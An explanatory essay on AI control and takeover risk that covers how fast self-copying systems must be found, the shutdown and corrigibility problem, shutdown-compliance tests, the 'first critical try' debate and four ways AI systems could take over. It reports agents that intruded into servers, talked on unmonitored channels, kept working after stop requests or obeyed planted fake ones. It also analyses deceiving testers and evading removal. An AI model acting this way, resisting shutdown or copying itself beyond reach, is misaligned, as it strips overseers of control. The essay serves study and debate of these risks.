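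A few days' delay in discovery can decide whether responders are able to remove every copy of the system. If people find it on day 47, there are about 105 copies, and the responders finish in just over a week. On day 53 there are 190, and the job takes four weeks. On day 55 there are 232, and four weeks later 680 remain, even though the responders have removed 560.

Changing the numbers shows what moves the deadline most:

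| Doubling time | Copies removed per day | Copies at which growth wins | Deadline for discovery, from one copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 20 | 202 | 54 days |
| 7 days | 40 | 404 | 61 days |
| 7 days | 200 | 2,020 | 77 days |
| 14 days | 20 | 404 | 121 days |
| 3.5 days | 20 | 101 | 23 days |

Doubling the number of responders gains only one doubling time, here a week, and ten times as many responders gain about 23 days. Halving the speed of growth more than doubles the time available. The starting number also matters, since a system that begins with 100 copies reaches 202 in about 7 days. Anthropic took 12 to 16 weeks to discover the earliest of its agents' intrusions, longer than any deadline in the table except the one for 14-day doubling.

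The model omits some factors that would make the responders' task easier. Growth would slow as the system ran short of money or suitable computers. More copies would also be easier to notice, so discovery would probably come sooner than a fixed date suggests. With only one or two copies, a chance failure could end the spread. The model also omits factors that would make the situation worse. The last remaining copies might be the best hidden, and each copy may do damage before it is removed.

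The most important assumption is that responders remove a fixed number of copies each day. If they could instead remove a fixed share, for example by persuading cloud companies to block every copy that matched a known pattern, there might be no deadline. With a 7-day doubling time, removing just under a tenth of the copies each day would stop the growth, whether there are 200 copies or 200,000. Responders can only do this if the copies share a feature that software can recognise and the owners of the computers cooperate.

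## Would an AI system accept being corrected?

A correction can fail because the faulty system resists it, even if people can reach every copy and have a replacement. OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face intrusion describes no agent resisting its own shutdown, and today's systems mostly lack the means to do so. The worry is about more capable systems and starts from an argument about goals.

Suppose a hospital trains a booking agent to keep waiting times short, and the agent learns to turn away patients with complicated conditions because their appointments take longer. When the engineers notice, they decide to retrain it. Judged by the agent's current goal, retraining is a bad outcome because waiting times will rise. Shutdown is also bad, because the agent can't shorten any queue once it is off. If the agent can plan ahead and has a way to prevent either outcome, its goal gives it a reason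 to do so, even without a survival instinct. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) quotes Stuart Russell, one of its authors: "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead".

Understanding exactly what its makers had meant would not make an agent accept correction. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues point out in *Corrigibility* (2015) that an agent acts on the goal it has, so if it learns that its programmers intended a different one, it gains a reason to hide the mismatch from them.

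### The shutdown problem

Soares and colleagues call a system corrigible if it tolerates or helps with its makers' attempts to alter it or turn it off, does not manipulate or deceive them, repairs broken safety measures or at least reports them, and builds new systems only if those are corrigible as well. To study the idea, they reduced it to an agent with a shutdown button. The agent has a utility function, a rule that gives every outcome a number, and it picks the action with the highest expected number. They looked for a utility function that would meet five requirements:

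1. The agent shuts down when someone presses the button.
2. It has no incentive to stop people pressing the button.
3. It has no incentive to press the button itself or to get someone else to.
4. Any new agents or programs it builds also obey the button.
5. Otherwise it pursues its normal task.

The first difficulty is deciding how many points an agent should get for being shut down. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the agent expects 100 points for finishing its work, that there is an even chance someone will press the shutdown button first, and that the agent can give up 10 points to guarantee either that the button is pressed or that it isn't.

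| Points for shutting down | Leave the button alone | Pay 10 to prevent the press | Pay 10 to cause the press |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 90 | −10 |
| 200 | 150 | 90 | 190 |
| 100 | 100 | 90 | 90 |

An agent that gets no points for being shut down does best by blocking the button. If the designers reward shutdown generously, the agent does best by getting itself shut down, and if it can't reach the button, it might do deliberate harm so that people press it. The agent leaves the button alone only if the reward is close to the value of its work, here between 80 and 120 points, and the easier it is to interfere, the closer the match has to be. The match also breaks once the agent finds a way to earn 500 points from its work, which gives it a reason to block the button again.

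Stuart Armstrong, another of the authors, had proposed a reward that adjusts itself. When someone presses the button, the agent receives its ordinary points for shutting down, $U_S$, plus a correction:

$$f = E[U_N \mid \text{not pressed}] - E[U_S \mid \text{pressed}]$$

Here $U_N$ is the score for normal work and $E$ is the expected value, which the agent recalculates for each action it considers. The correction makes the agent's expected score the same whether or not someone presses the button, whatever the agent does. An agent built this way shuts down when the button is pressed and won't give up any of its score to influence whether the button is pressed.

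Soares and colleagues found two faults in the scheme. One is that the agent has no reason to make the machines it controls obey the shutdown button. Suppose it is writing software for heavy machinery on a building site. With a little extra effort, it could make the machines stop when someone presses the button. It won't, because the scheme compensates it in full for whatever it would lose in a shutdown, so the machines may keep running after the agent itself has shut down. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, found a related weakness in a simpler version of the scheme, in which the agent would use the button's hardware for another purpose if doing so were even slightly useful.

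The other fault is that the agent can gain by arranging its own shutdown after bad outcomes. Suppose it gets 10 points if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. If it just watches, it expects 5 points. But it could build an arm that presses its shutdown button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only after heads, so the expected value of "not pressed" is 10, and the correction gives the agent 10 points after tails as well. The agent therefore builds the arm. A more powerful agent with the same flaw might take wild gambles and arrange for its own shutdown in all but the best outcomes.

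Soares and colleagues left the problem of building an AI system that accepts correction open in 2015, and *The Veto Variable* (2026) still describes it as unsolved. Safe shutdown is hard even to define. An agent halfway through constructing a building could endanger people nearby if it stopped immediately, but an agent that first takes down what it has built must keep running for days. *Human Control* (2023) defines a variant of corrigibility that requires the agent to follow shutdown instructions without improperly influencing them, and proves that an agent with this property shuts down appropriately and avoids harming its user. Engineers could aim for this property, but they would still have to train a system that has it.

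### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues start from a different sort of agent, one that aims to do what is best for a particular person but isn't certain what that is. When the agent has an action in mind, it can act at once, bypassing the off switch, or it can switch itself off. It can also propose the action and wait, which leaves the person free to switch it off.

Suppose the action is worth +10 to the person with probability 0.7 and −20 with probability 0.3, and the person can tell which. Switching off is worth 0. The other two choices come to:

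$$\text{act: } 0.7 \times 10 - 0.3 \times 20 = 1 \qquad \text{defer: } 0.7 \times 10 + 0.3 \times 0 = 7$$

Deferring to a person is the agent's best choice because the person allows good actions and blocks bad ones. The agent benefits from having an off switch because it learns something when the person presses it. A switch that went off at random would give it no information, and so no reason to defer. If the person never errs, deferring is never worse than the alternatives, however confident the agent is.

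People do err. If the person makes the wrong call with probability $e$, deferring is worth

$$0.7 \times 10(1-e) - 0.3 \times 20e = 7 - 13e$$

Deferring beats acting at once as long as $e$ is below $6/13$, or about 0.46, so a judge only a little better than a coin toss is good enough. But if the probability of +10 rises to 0.95, acting at once is worth 8.5 and deferring is worth $9.5 - 10.5e$, so the limit on $e$ falls to about 0.095. An agent that would have deferred to someone who is wrong one time in five would then override that person.

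| Agent's probability that the action is good | Worth of acting | Worth of deferring to a perfect judge | Highest error rate at which deferring still wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1 | 7 | 46% |
| 0.95 | 8.5 | 9.5 | 9.5% |
| 0.99 | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2.0% |
| 0.999 | 9.97 | 9.99 | 0.2% |

Deference therefore weakens as the agent grows surer of itself or the person becomes less reliable. This is sometimes right. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, which should not offer the toddler an off switch. But it is dangerous when the agent is overconfident. Suppose a good action is worth 10, a bad one −20, and not acting 0. The true probability that the action is good is 0.7, but the agent believes it is 0.95, and the person errs 20% of the time. The agent acts without deferring, for an average value of 1, although deferring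 would have averaged 4.4.

Designers can't solve this problem by making the agent as unsure as possible about what people want, because such an agent would be of little use. Greater ability may also make the problem worse by giving a system better grounds for confidence and making its actions harder for people to understand.

In the off-switch game, the person's decision is the agent's only source of information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that an agent with other sources might disable the switch, learn what it needs elsewhere and then decide for itself. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) works out the agent's best choice for any beliefs and any pattern of human error, but it still models only one decision. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) drops the assumption that the person sees everything the agent sees. The agent then sometimes has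 a reason not to defer even to a perfectly rational person, and giving that person more information can make the agent defer less.

Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, argues that an agent might lack a motive to wait, because it might not value learning or might doubt that it will learn what people actually prefer. Soares and colleagues raised a similar objection in 2015, that uncertainty helps only if the truth is among the possibilities the agent considers. Their example is an agent told to maximise people's inner satisfaction. It may be unsure whether opiates or stimulants satisfy people more, and willing to learn, but it would still resist anyone who tried to switch it off to stop it drugging people.

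### Incomplete preferences

The philosopher Elliott Thornley thinks the problem comes from an assumption that most of these models share, that the agent's preferences are complete. In *The Shutdown Problem*, Thornley proves that agents meeting this and some other innocent-looking conditions will often try to prevent or cause their own shutdown, even when they lose something by doing so. If an agent with complete preferences is indifferent between two outcomes, a slight improvement to either one will make the agent choose it. That is why the reward in the button example has to be close to the value of the work, and would have to equal it exactly if the agent lost nothing by interfering.

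Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, proposes training agents that may prefer one future to another only if they run for the same length of time in both. Between futures of different lengths, the agent would have no preference, however good or bad either is, which in Thornley's usage means that it chooses between them at random. He compares this to someone who has no preference between pistachio and mint ice cream, and none between pistachio and mint with chocolate chips, yet prefers mint with chips to plain mint. The chips improve the mint without making it preferable to pistachio.

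In the real world nearly every action leaves some chance of an early shutdown and some chance of a late one. Thornley shows that, with a few further conditions, such an agent acts as though it could not affect those chances. Suppose it will achieve 10 points if it runs briefly and 50 if it runs for long, with an even chance of each. For 2 points it can tamper with the button, which raises the chance of a long run to 99%. An ordinary agent compares expected values:

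$$0.5 \times 10 + 0.5 \times 50 = 30 \quad \text{against} \quad 0.01 \times 8 + 0.99 \times 48 = 47.6$$

An agent that weighs outcomes by their probabilities tampers with the shutdown button. Thornley's agent ignores the probabilities and adds up what it would achieve for each length of time it might run before shutdown. The total is $10 + 50 = 60$ if it leaves the button alone and $8 + 48 = 56$ if it tampers, so it doesn't tamper. A version of this agent that cared only about making paperclips would also leave the button alone, so developers could have this protection even if they had got the goal wrong.

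To train the trait, researchers run the agent many times in the same small environment, give it less reward for repeating a length it has already chosen, and prevent it from remembering its earlier choices. In the $i$-th run, they multiply the reward by

$$\lambda^{\,a - \frac{i-1}{k}}$$

where $\lambda$ is a number below 1, $a$ is how often the agent has already chosen this length, and $k$ is how many lengths are available. With $\lambda = 0.9$ and two lengths, an agent that chose the long run four times in a row earns 0.81 of the normal reward for choosing it a fifth time and 1.23 times the normal reward for the short one. Since it can't remember what it did before, its best policy is to choose at random.

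Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), including Thornley, tested this in *Towards Shutdownable Agents* with agents that collect coins on grids of up to 25 squares, where pressing a button delays shutdown. On grids they had never seen, agents trained by two methods scored 0.75 and 0.77 for randomness, where 1 means choosing perfectly evenly between two run lengths. A language model answering multiple-choice questions about similar grids scored 0.96. These are early results in very simple settings, and the agents could do nothing more elaborate than press a button.

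An old objection to incomplete preferences is the money pump, a series of trades after which the agent has paid for something it could have had for free. An agent that foresaw this might fill the gaps in its preferences to protect itself. Thornley replies that it could instead make a plan at the start and stick to it. Some philosophers consider that irrational, but Thornley only needs it to be possible.

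The loss of performance is harder to dismiss. Thorstad (2026) calls it a "safety tax" in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*. On a grid where the agent can collect a coin worth 2, or press the button and have time to reach one worth 4, a fully neutral agent presses half the time and averages 3, while an ordinary agent always gets 4. If the second coin were worth 400, the neutral agent would still press only half the time. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure of usefulness doesn't show this loss, because it scores an agent against the best result for however long it chose to run. Outside such grids, Thornley's agent would rarely have to choose at random, but it would still give no weight to running longer, even when that would do more good.

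The proposal also works better for shutdown than for retraining. An agent that wants paperclips and doesn't care how long it runs would still seem to have a reason to avoid being altered while running, since an altered agent would make fewer paperclips in the same time. Developers would have to shut it down and then start a corrected version.

### Training a system to accept correction

Developers could try to train a model directly to accept correction, as they train it not to flatter. Soares and colleagues doubt that penalties for deception or for blocking a shutdown button would be enough, because an agent that still has a reason to resist would look for methods that the penalties don't cover. They compare such penalties to adding a cooling element to a toaster that burns bread.

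Thornley supports training against resistance but thinks it might fail. Developers may reward the wrong thing, the agent may learn the wrong lesson from the right rewards, nobody can reliably check what it has learned, and it may start working against its training partway through. What counts as resistance is also complicated, because it is acceptable for an agent to avoid shutdown by pleasing its user but not by manipulating them.

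Paul Christiano is more hopeful. As *The Veto Variable* summarises his view, training that rewards deference and penalises avoiding shutdown could make corrigibility self-reinforcing, because a roughly corrigible agent would help people find and fix its remaining faults and so become more corrigible over time. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has examined the opposite possibility, that training produces systems which pretend to accept correction in order to protect their goals, and he leaves the question open. According to *The Veto Variable*, no result yet settles which possibility is right.

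*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) proposes giving a shutdown instruction absolute priority, so that no amount of success at other tasks could outweigh disobeying it. The priority must depend on what the person says, or the agent would have an incentive to shut down even when nobody had asked. Soares and colleagues noticed a hazard in absolute rules. An agent that puts protecting its ability to shut down above everything else might use enormous resources repeatedly checking that it can still shut down.

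Goldstein and Robinson (2024), in *Shutdown-seeking AI*, propose making shutdown an agent's only final goal, so that it does useful work in order to be shut down. This removes its motive to stay on. The agent could instead manipulate people into pressing the shutdown button, a concern Soares and colleagues raised, but Goldstein and Robinson argue that designers can overcome this problem.

### Do trained systems have this motive?

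Thorstad doubts that the theory shows much about catastrophe. Staying switched on may help with one of an agent's goals but conflict with others, such as respecting what people want. A catastrophe would also badly set back most goals, so an agent about to cause one would often have its own reasons to stop. He compares a shutdown request to telling his dog to drop something it has picked up. The dog would rather eat it until he tells it to drop it, and then it prefers to drop it. People who urgently ask a machine to stop also probably know of some danger, so the request itself is informative.

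He is equally unconvinced by Krakovna and Kramar's theorem that trained agents will probably avoid shutdown in certain unfamiliar situations, because it assumes that every goal consistent with good behaviour in training is equally likely. By that reasoning, someone who had learned not to steal garden snakes might well steal an albino one. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) similarly objects to an older theorem because facts about most possible goals reveal little about how a particular agent will behave.

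These replies weaken the claim that resistance is the default. They are less reassuring about a system that has already gone wrong, because they rely on it caring what people want or treating their alarm as evidence. The off-switch game shows that a system that is sure enough of itself will discount that alarm and conclude that the people are mistaken. Thorstad answers that a system can fall short of perfect alignment without being so indifferent to people that it ignores an emphatic warning of catastrophe, but nobody has measured how far short it can fall before it becomes that indifferent.

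### Evidence from tests

In tests, models have sometimes acted to avoid shutdown or retraining. Some researchers see this as an early sign of the motive that the theory predicts, while Thorstad and others think the models were simply continuing an assigned task under unclear instructions. Clearer instructions have greatly reduced the behaviour.

Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026), in *ShutdownMod*, tried to remove the ambiguity. They inserted requests to stop into records of agents at work and gave each model a way to check a digital signature showing that the request was genuine. They ran 63,000 such tests on seven recent models. The models failed to comply in 0.8% and 3.6% of cases drawn from two collections of programming tasks, and in 1.4% of cases drawn from real developers' sessions. The highest failure rate for any model in a single setting was 11.7%, for the open-weight Qwen 3.8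 27B. Four models failed at most 1.1% of the time in every setting, but none complied every time.

Some models continued even after confirming that the request was genuine, often saying that the task came first or was nearly finished. Biyani and colleagues caution that these stated reasons don't establish a motive.

Much of the remaining behaviour depended on who had sent the request. On one set of programming tasks, Claude Fable 5 always complied when it could check the signature but failed to comply in 23% of cases when it couldn't. That caution makes an agent harder to sabotage. When the researchers hid fake stop requests in files that the agents were reading, Fable 5 obeyed one of 32, while Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro obeyed 26.

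The tests measure whether a model obeys a request to stop. They do not show whether it would act beforehand to prevent such a request, which is the behaviour the theory is mostly about. Even a low rate of disobedience can matter when many agents run at once. If 1% of the roughly 1,200 agents on OpenAI's message board had ignored a stop request, about 12 would have kept working. Their operator could still have stopped them by cutting off the machines they ran on.

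## Is there only one chance to get a dangerous system right?

If a model today ignores a request to stop, its developer can study what went wrong and retrain it. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the co-founder and the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue that nobody will be able to do this with the first AI system capable of overpowering humanity. That system would have to be safe without a trial run, because a serious fault would leave no one able to correct it. Researchers call this the "first critical try".

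### Before and After

Yudkowsky and Soares make the argument in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025), they think that anyone who builds superhuman AI will lose control of it by default. *A non-review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, an online discussion, reproduces the central passage. Before, an AI is too weak to kill everyone or to resist attempts to change its goals. After, a superintelligence (an AI far better than people at nearly every mental task) must never try to kill everyone, because it would succeed. The argument has four steps:

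1. Developers can test their methods safely only on systems from Before, whose failures people survive.
2. Such a system has no realistic chance of taking over, so its good behaviour reveals little about what it would do with one.
3. A system from After does have the chance. If it takes that chance, nobody can use the failure to improve the next design.
4. Whatever developers do to make systems safe therefore has to work the first time it matters.

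Yudkowsky and Soares compare testing an AI before it can take over to testing a colleague, Bob, whom you are thinking of making dictator of your country. You could first make him mock dictator of your town, but the townspeople could still beat him up and deny him the job, so his restraint there would be poor evidence of what he would do with an army. Developers could try to fool an AI into believing it can take over, then watch what it does. To trust the result, they would need a theory of how its mind works in both the staged situation and the real one, and that theory would be untested.

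Invented numbers show why the second step matters. Suppose developers think there is a 20% chance that a new system would take over if it could. A harmless system passes their safety tests 99% of the time. If a dangerous one hides its intentions badly and passes only 10% of the time, a pass lowers the 20% to

$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.1}{0.2 \times 0.1 + 0.8 \times 0.99} \approx 0.025$$

If the dangerous system hides its intentions well and passes 95% of the time, the same formula gives 0.19. The developers see a pass in both cases, but in the second they learn almost nothing from it.

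One participant in the discussion objects that a change of setting matters only if it affects the thing in question; a machine built in America, for example, usually works in Australia. Another answers that this change does matter, because a system with a real chance of taking over can gain something by misbehaving that weaker systems mostly can't. The argument shows that developers must rely on a step they can't rehearse exactly, but not how likely that step is to fail, which depends on how systems acquire their goals and how well they can hide them.

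### When trial and error fails

The AI alignment researcher John Wentworth gives a broader account in *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails*. Engineers in most fields try a design, see what goes wrong and change it until it works. Wentworth thinks people will probably survive advanced AI if developers can keep doing this, so he wants researchers to concentrate on situations where they can't. Two such situations are well known. A system's abilities might jump so suddenly that the first design to make the jump has to be right, or a system might behave well to deceive its testers. He considers other causes of failure more robust than either.

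One way trial and error can fail is that people reward hiding problems. Wentworth imagines an executive who pays programmers to reduce the error messages on a dashboard. The programmers make the software fail silently, and customers have as much trouble as before. He thinks developers do something similar when they train a model on human approval, since this removes the faults that judges notice and leaves the ones they overlook.

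The sycophantic GPT-4o update partly supports Wentworth's worry, though OpenAI's staff recognised the fault within days. Developers can also check a model with tests that weren't used in its training. The worry is strongest for faults that nobody has thought to test for.

Developers may also not know what to ask. In another of Wentworth's examples, somebody uses an AI to design a cheap fusion generator for the garage and shares the plans online. The generator works perfectly, but nobody asks whether it could easily become a bomb, which the AI would have answered truthfully. An adviser doesn't solve the problem if people can't judge the advice. Wentworth describes a medieval lord whose enemy is making gunpowder. If one AI told the lord that the powder would explode and another that it let people see distant places, he wouldn't know enough to tell which was right.

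Some harms also appear too slowly for tests to catch. Leaded petrol made engines run more smoothly, and a laboratory trial would have had to last decades to reveal what it did to people. The harm to those already exposed was permanent, but governments were still able to phase it out, because lead in petrol didn't stop anyone from banning it. Wentworth's cases therefore explain why people might find a fault too late, but the fault is uncorrectable only if something also prevents people from acting on the discovery.

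### What makes a try critical

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues that the phrase "first critical try" can make ordinary risks sound special. Drinking from a new bottle of water is a critical try, because someone killed by poison in it couldn't learn from the mistake. It isn't worrying, though, because poison is very unlikely. A try deserves concern only if failure would be terrible and reasonably likely.

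To prevent an AI takeover, people must succeed with every system able to take over, not only the first. The first such system might be harmless and a later one might not be. If each has an independent 1% chance of taking over, the chance that 50 of them all leave people in control is $0.99^{50}$, or about 61%.

Carlsmith also points out that developers can still learn from smaller failures. They might catch a system attempting a takeover that was bound to fail, and they can do research on weaker systems throughout. He grants that this may not teach them enough, particularly if systems deliberately behave well during testing.

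Being unsure whether a system is safe is also different from having to do something difficult to make it safe. Carlsmith imagines scientists who want to run an experiment near a supervolcano and think it has a 10% chance of triggering an eruption. The experiment may be harmless however they run it, or it may trigger an eruption however they run it. Likewise, AI systems may never develop a wish to deceive their developers, in which case ordinary training would succeed without special skill. That would be luck from the developers' point of view, and Carlsmith still calls it extremely scary to go ahead with a serious chance of catastrophe.

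### Four ways AI systems could be able to take over

A *decisive strategic advantage* is a position from which one or more AI systems could disempower humanity if they tried. Carlsmith places the critical moment at the point when AI systems gain this position. Before then, people are safe because AI systems can't take over, while afterwards their safety depends on the systems not choosing to. The change could be gradual, since each new generation of systems might have a somewhat better chance of success than the last, and people might not notice when the odds became dangerous.

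He distinguishes four cases by who would have to act. They leave different amounts of room for correction.

| Who could take over | Room for correction once it starts | How people might prevent the situation |
|---|---|---|
| One system alone | Almost none | Keep the rest of the world strong enough to stop any single system |
| Several systems that coordinate | Little, unless one refuses or exposes the others | Rely less on AI to restrain AI, and deny systems private channels |
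| Many systems acting separately within a short period | Some, if people can handle many failures at once | Keep the capacity to replace many systems together |
| Many systems acting separately over a long period | The most, since people can respond to each in turn | Find and reverse each attempt before others follow |

The first critical try is usually read as involving one system acting alone. Carlsmith counts copies of the same weights as one system if they work towards the same result in the world, so a single system could be running on thousands of machines. He thinks people should try to keep any system from reaching this position by spreading power widely, including the power that AI provides, and by constantly improving defensive technology. This becomes much harder if a system can quickly copy or improve itself, or if one developer's system starts far ahead of the rest.

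People may need one powerful AI to restrain another. A company could use AI to defend its network against an AI hacker, or to supervise an assistant whose work its staff can't follow. No single system could then take over, but all of them together might if they coordinated. Carlsmith thinks this situation is hard to avoid if development continues at its present pace.

Whether AI systems could act together also depends on whether they can communicate unobserved, as OpenAI's agents did at first on their message board. Developers can reduce the danger by monitoring such channels and by using simpler programs and human staff for some of the checks. Carlsmith doubts that people could stop highly superintelligent systems from coordinating where people can't follow what the systems are doing.

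Having many systems gives less protection if they share a fault. Suppose a takeover needs five systems, each from a different company and each with a 10% chance of joining. If the chances are independent, the probability that all five join is $0.1^5$, or one in 100,000. If the companies built their systems on the same faulty base model, the probability could be as high as 10%.

Many AI systems that never communicate might still seek power at about the same time. A war or natural disaster could improve the odds for all of them at once. One system's visible attempt could prompt others to act before people tightened control, or to join what looked like the winning side. Carlsmith considers this case harder to avoid than coordination because cutting the channels between systems wouldn't prevent it. People could correct the situation only if they had enough working alternatives to be able to switch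 off many systems in the same week.

**Many systems acting separately over a long period.** Suppose a system escapes from a developer in one country, and an unrelated system escapes elsewhere six months later. If people need four months to regain full control after each escape, they will have dealt with the first before the second happens. If a system escapes every week, they will be dealing with about 17 escapes at any time, and could lose control even though they could have handled any one of them alone. Of the two cases without coordination, this one is easier to prevent, because people have more time to notice and correct each attempt.

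All four cases assume that AI systems try to seize power. People could also lose control gradually without any such attempt.

### Many tests before the last one

Critics reply that before developers build the first dangerous system, they will have tested hundreds of others, many of them nearly as capable.

An alignment researcher in the discussion quoted above makes this case by imagining an AI model, Bob, that is promoted from intern to manager of other Bobs, then to mayor of a town and later to head of a province. He thinks it very unlikely that a wish for power would go undetected through every promotion while the Bobs were still failing at other tasks. He expects visible failures of growing size, and if things end badly, he expects that developers will have had "many shots and missed them all". He does accept that if AI models deeply embedded in the world's infrastructure all turned malicious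 at once, the damage could extend to human extinction.

Clara Collier raised a similar objection in a review for Asterisk magazine, arguing that slow and continuous progress gives developers more than one attempt. *Contra Collier on IABIED* responds with the analogy of an asteroid detected late, which people would have only one chance to deflect, however much they already knew about spacecraft. The essay adds that the book's scenario doesn't depend on a sudden leap in ability, and that developers can learn something from a weak AI's failed attempt to take over, but not how a strong AI would behave.

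Both sides agree that a final untested step exists, but they disagree about whether earlier systems would reveal the danger. A system might try a takeover with a 10% chance of success if it expected its developer to replace it soon with a system that had other goals. If the attempt failed, it would be valuable evidence. A patient system whose successors shared its goals would have more reason to wait.

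The incidents of 2026 support the critics in one respect, because agents misbehaved often and clumsily, and people could eventually reconstruct what they had done. But the agents were trying to get test answers and had little reason to wait for a better moment to misbehave. OpenAI's staff also misread the early signs, so the visible failures helped only once somebody understood them.

### Rehearsing at lower stakes

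People sometimes succeed at a hard technical task on the first attempt. Carlsmith's example is the Moon landing, which worked because engineers had practised on similar but less dangerous tasks.

In *Will there be warning shots?*, an online supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares use the same programme to argue the opposite. In January 1967 a fire during a launch rehearsal killed the three astronauts of Apollo 1. NASA's engineers understood every component, traced the probable cause to damaged wiring near a leaking coolant line, and changed the spacecraft. Six of the seven later missions sent to land on the Moon succeeded. AI developers usually can't trace a fault this way, so they retrain the model until the fault becomes rare.

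*If AI alignment is only as hard as building the steam engine* argues that even a fairly easy problem is deadly if there is no second attempt. Nicolas-Joseph Cugnot built a steam-powered vehicle in 1769 without brakes, which earlier steam devices had not needed. He allegedly hit a wall, but other inventors carried on. A commenter objects that developers will have trained many smaller versions of a system before the dangerous one. The objection is fair, but the smaller versions help only if they need the same safeguards as the dangerous one.

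Evan Hubinger, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, has proposed a way to rehearse aligning a dangerous system. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, written in late 2025, he judged that most models were well aligned but thought they were the easy case, because people could still read what a model had done and tell whether it was wrong, and models that hid bad intentions hid them badly. He expected both advantages to fade. Developers would then have to design a training process they could trust even when they couldn't check the result, a problem he calls "one-shotting alignment".

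He suggests practising on "model organisms", which are models that researchers train to have a particular fault. Since the researchers know the fault, they can check whether a method finds or removes it before they use the method on a system whose faults they don't know. He also wants better tools for examining a model's internal calculations, because a system that learns to behave well in tests may not learn to disguise those calculations.

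Hubinger once put a 5–10% chance on catastrophic misalignment arising from pre-training alone, but lowered it to 1–5% as larger models did not show it. He worried most about rewarding models for long tasks in the real world, such as running a business, where seeking money and influence helps a model succeed. He had put that risk at 20–25% and said developers had barely begun such training. His method of building model organisms is limited because they have only the faults that researchers thought to give them, and Wentworth's fusion generator failed because of a question nobody had asked.

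### Would people act on a warning?

Lesser failures protect people only if they change what developers and governments do. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* argues that a warning has to happen, and early enough for people to react, and concludes that there may never be one that brings an adequate response. Yudkowsky and Soares point to COVID-19, after which governments still allowed most research that makes viruses more dangerous. They also note that an early disaster would probably involve a fairly weak AI. Developers might conclude that they need smarter AI to prevent the next one.

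They wrote in August 2025 that humanity had so far responded to the warnings with indifference. Developers have done more since then. In 2026, for example, OpenAI cancelled a launch and paused training, though the pauses ended within weeks.

### Slow adoption and resilient institutions

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the idea that there will be a single decisive moment. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they distinguish between advances in AI methods, the products people build with them, and the adoption of those products. They expect adoption to take decades because organisations have to change how they work. Factories also took decades to benefit from electric motors, since owners first had to redesign their buildings and production lines.

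Narayanan and Kapoor argue that nobody would give a system power over important decisions until it had performed reliably in less important ones, so errors would appear while they were still small. They would also invest in resilience, meaning institutions' capacity to absorb failures and recover, instead of relying on a prediction about superintelligence. In Carlsmith's terms, this would keep the world strong enough to resist any one system.

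Yudkowsky and Soares would answer that Bob can earn trust in his town while waiting for the country. This works only if a system is both patient and good at hiding, and Narayanan and Kapoor can reasonably ask for evidence that such systems exist. A second difficulty is that slow adoption protects people only from systems that need permission. Hugging Face never chose to adopt the agents that entered its servers. A developer can also use its best model in its own research long before a hospital or bank would accept it. Slow adoption would therefore protect better against faults in ordinary products than against a system that started inside an AI company.

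### Who thinks the danger is near?

The September estimates by Christiano, who sits on OpenAI's nonprofit board, imply that he expected the danger to grow. He put the risk at 4% over one year and 15% over three, so people who got through the first year would face a risk of about 11.5% over the next two, or nearly 6% a year.

He argues that automating AI research could set off a loop in which better systems make further improvements faster. He thinks the first six months after full automation could bring more progress in algorithms than the nearly ten years since the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. He also argues that training agents to get as much reward as they can could motivate them to evade control and cover their tracks. He regards the recent incidents as evidence that this worry is more than theoretical.

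By his November interview with Patel, he put the chance of an AI takeover within a year nearer 10% than 1%, and significantly above 10% if developers went ahead at full speed without precautions. He also saw about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year unless the industry slowed down. If only a superintelligence could take over, the last two estimates together imply a more than 30% chance that one built at full speed would do so.

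*OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the board member was speaking as a private citizen and admitted that few people share his view that companies should stop improving their algorithms now. The new evidence he gave for his concern included hundreds of mathematical results that OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems had produced in about a month.

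The rise from 4% to 10% may be smaller than it looks. The November figure gives only an order of magnitude, and 4% already rounds to 10% on that scale, because it is 2.5 times smaller than 10% but 4 times larger than 1%. The events also differ slightly, since the September figure is for loss of control and the November figure is for takeover.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concluded in February that current systems lacked the abilities needed for loss of control, although they were improving in relevant ways. That doesn't contradict Christiano, who was forecasting what developers might build in the following year. The report also predates the stronger models and the agent incidents of that summer.

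Other writers doubt the underlying argument. A review in Lawfare calls the central thesis of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* unproven. It lists three open questions: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds a superhuman system. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* argues that the case is much weaker than the book claims.

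Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) complain in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* that Yudkowsky and Soares offer no theory that data could refute (quoted in *Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom*). The three run Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work, so they have a commercial interest in the answer, but they have identified a real weakness. If dangerous systems behave well until they can win, good behaviour today is not evidence against the theory or for the systems' safety. Research that examines a model's internal workings might provide the missing evidence, because it doesn't depend on how the model chooses to behave.

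### What kind of evidence are these numbers?

Christiano says his percentages express his beliefs about roughly how big the problem is. He doesn't claim to have a model that produces precise or stable estimates. Insurers can estimate the risk of a house fire by counting past fires, but there are no past AI takeovers to count. His figures rest on his reading of AI progress, the incidents and arguments like those above. They are informed judgments, and agreement among experts who have read the same arguments is weaker evidence than the number of experts suggests.

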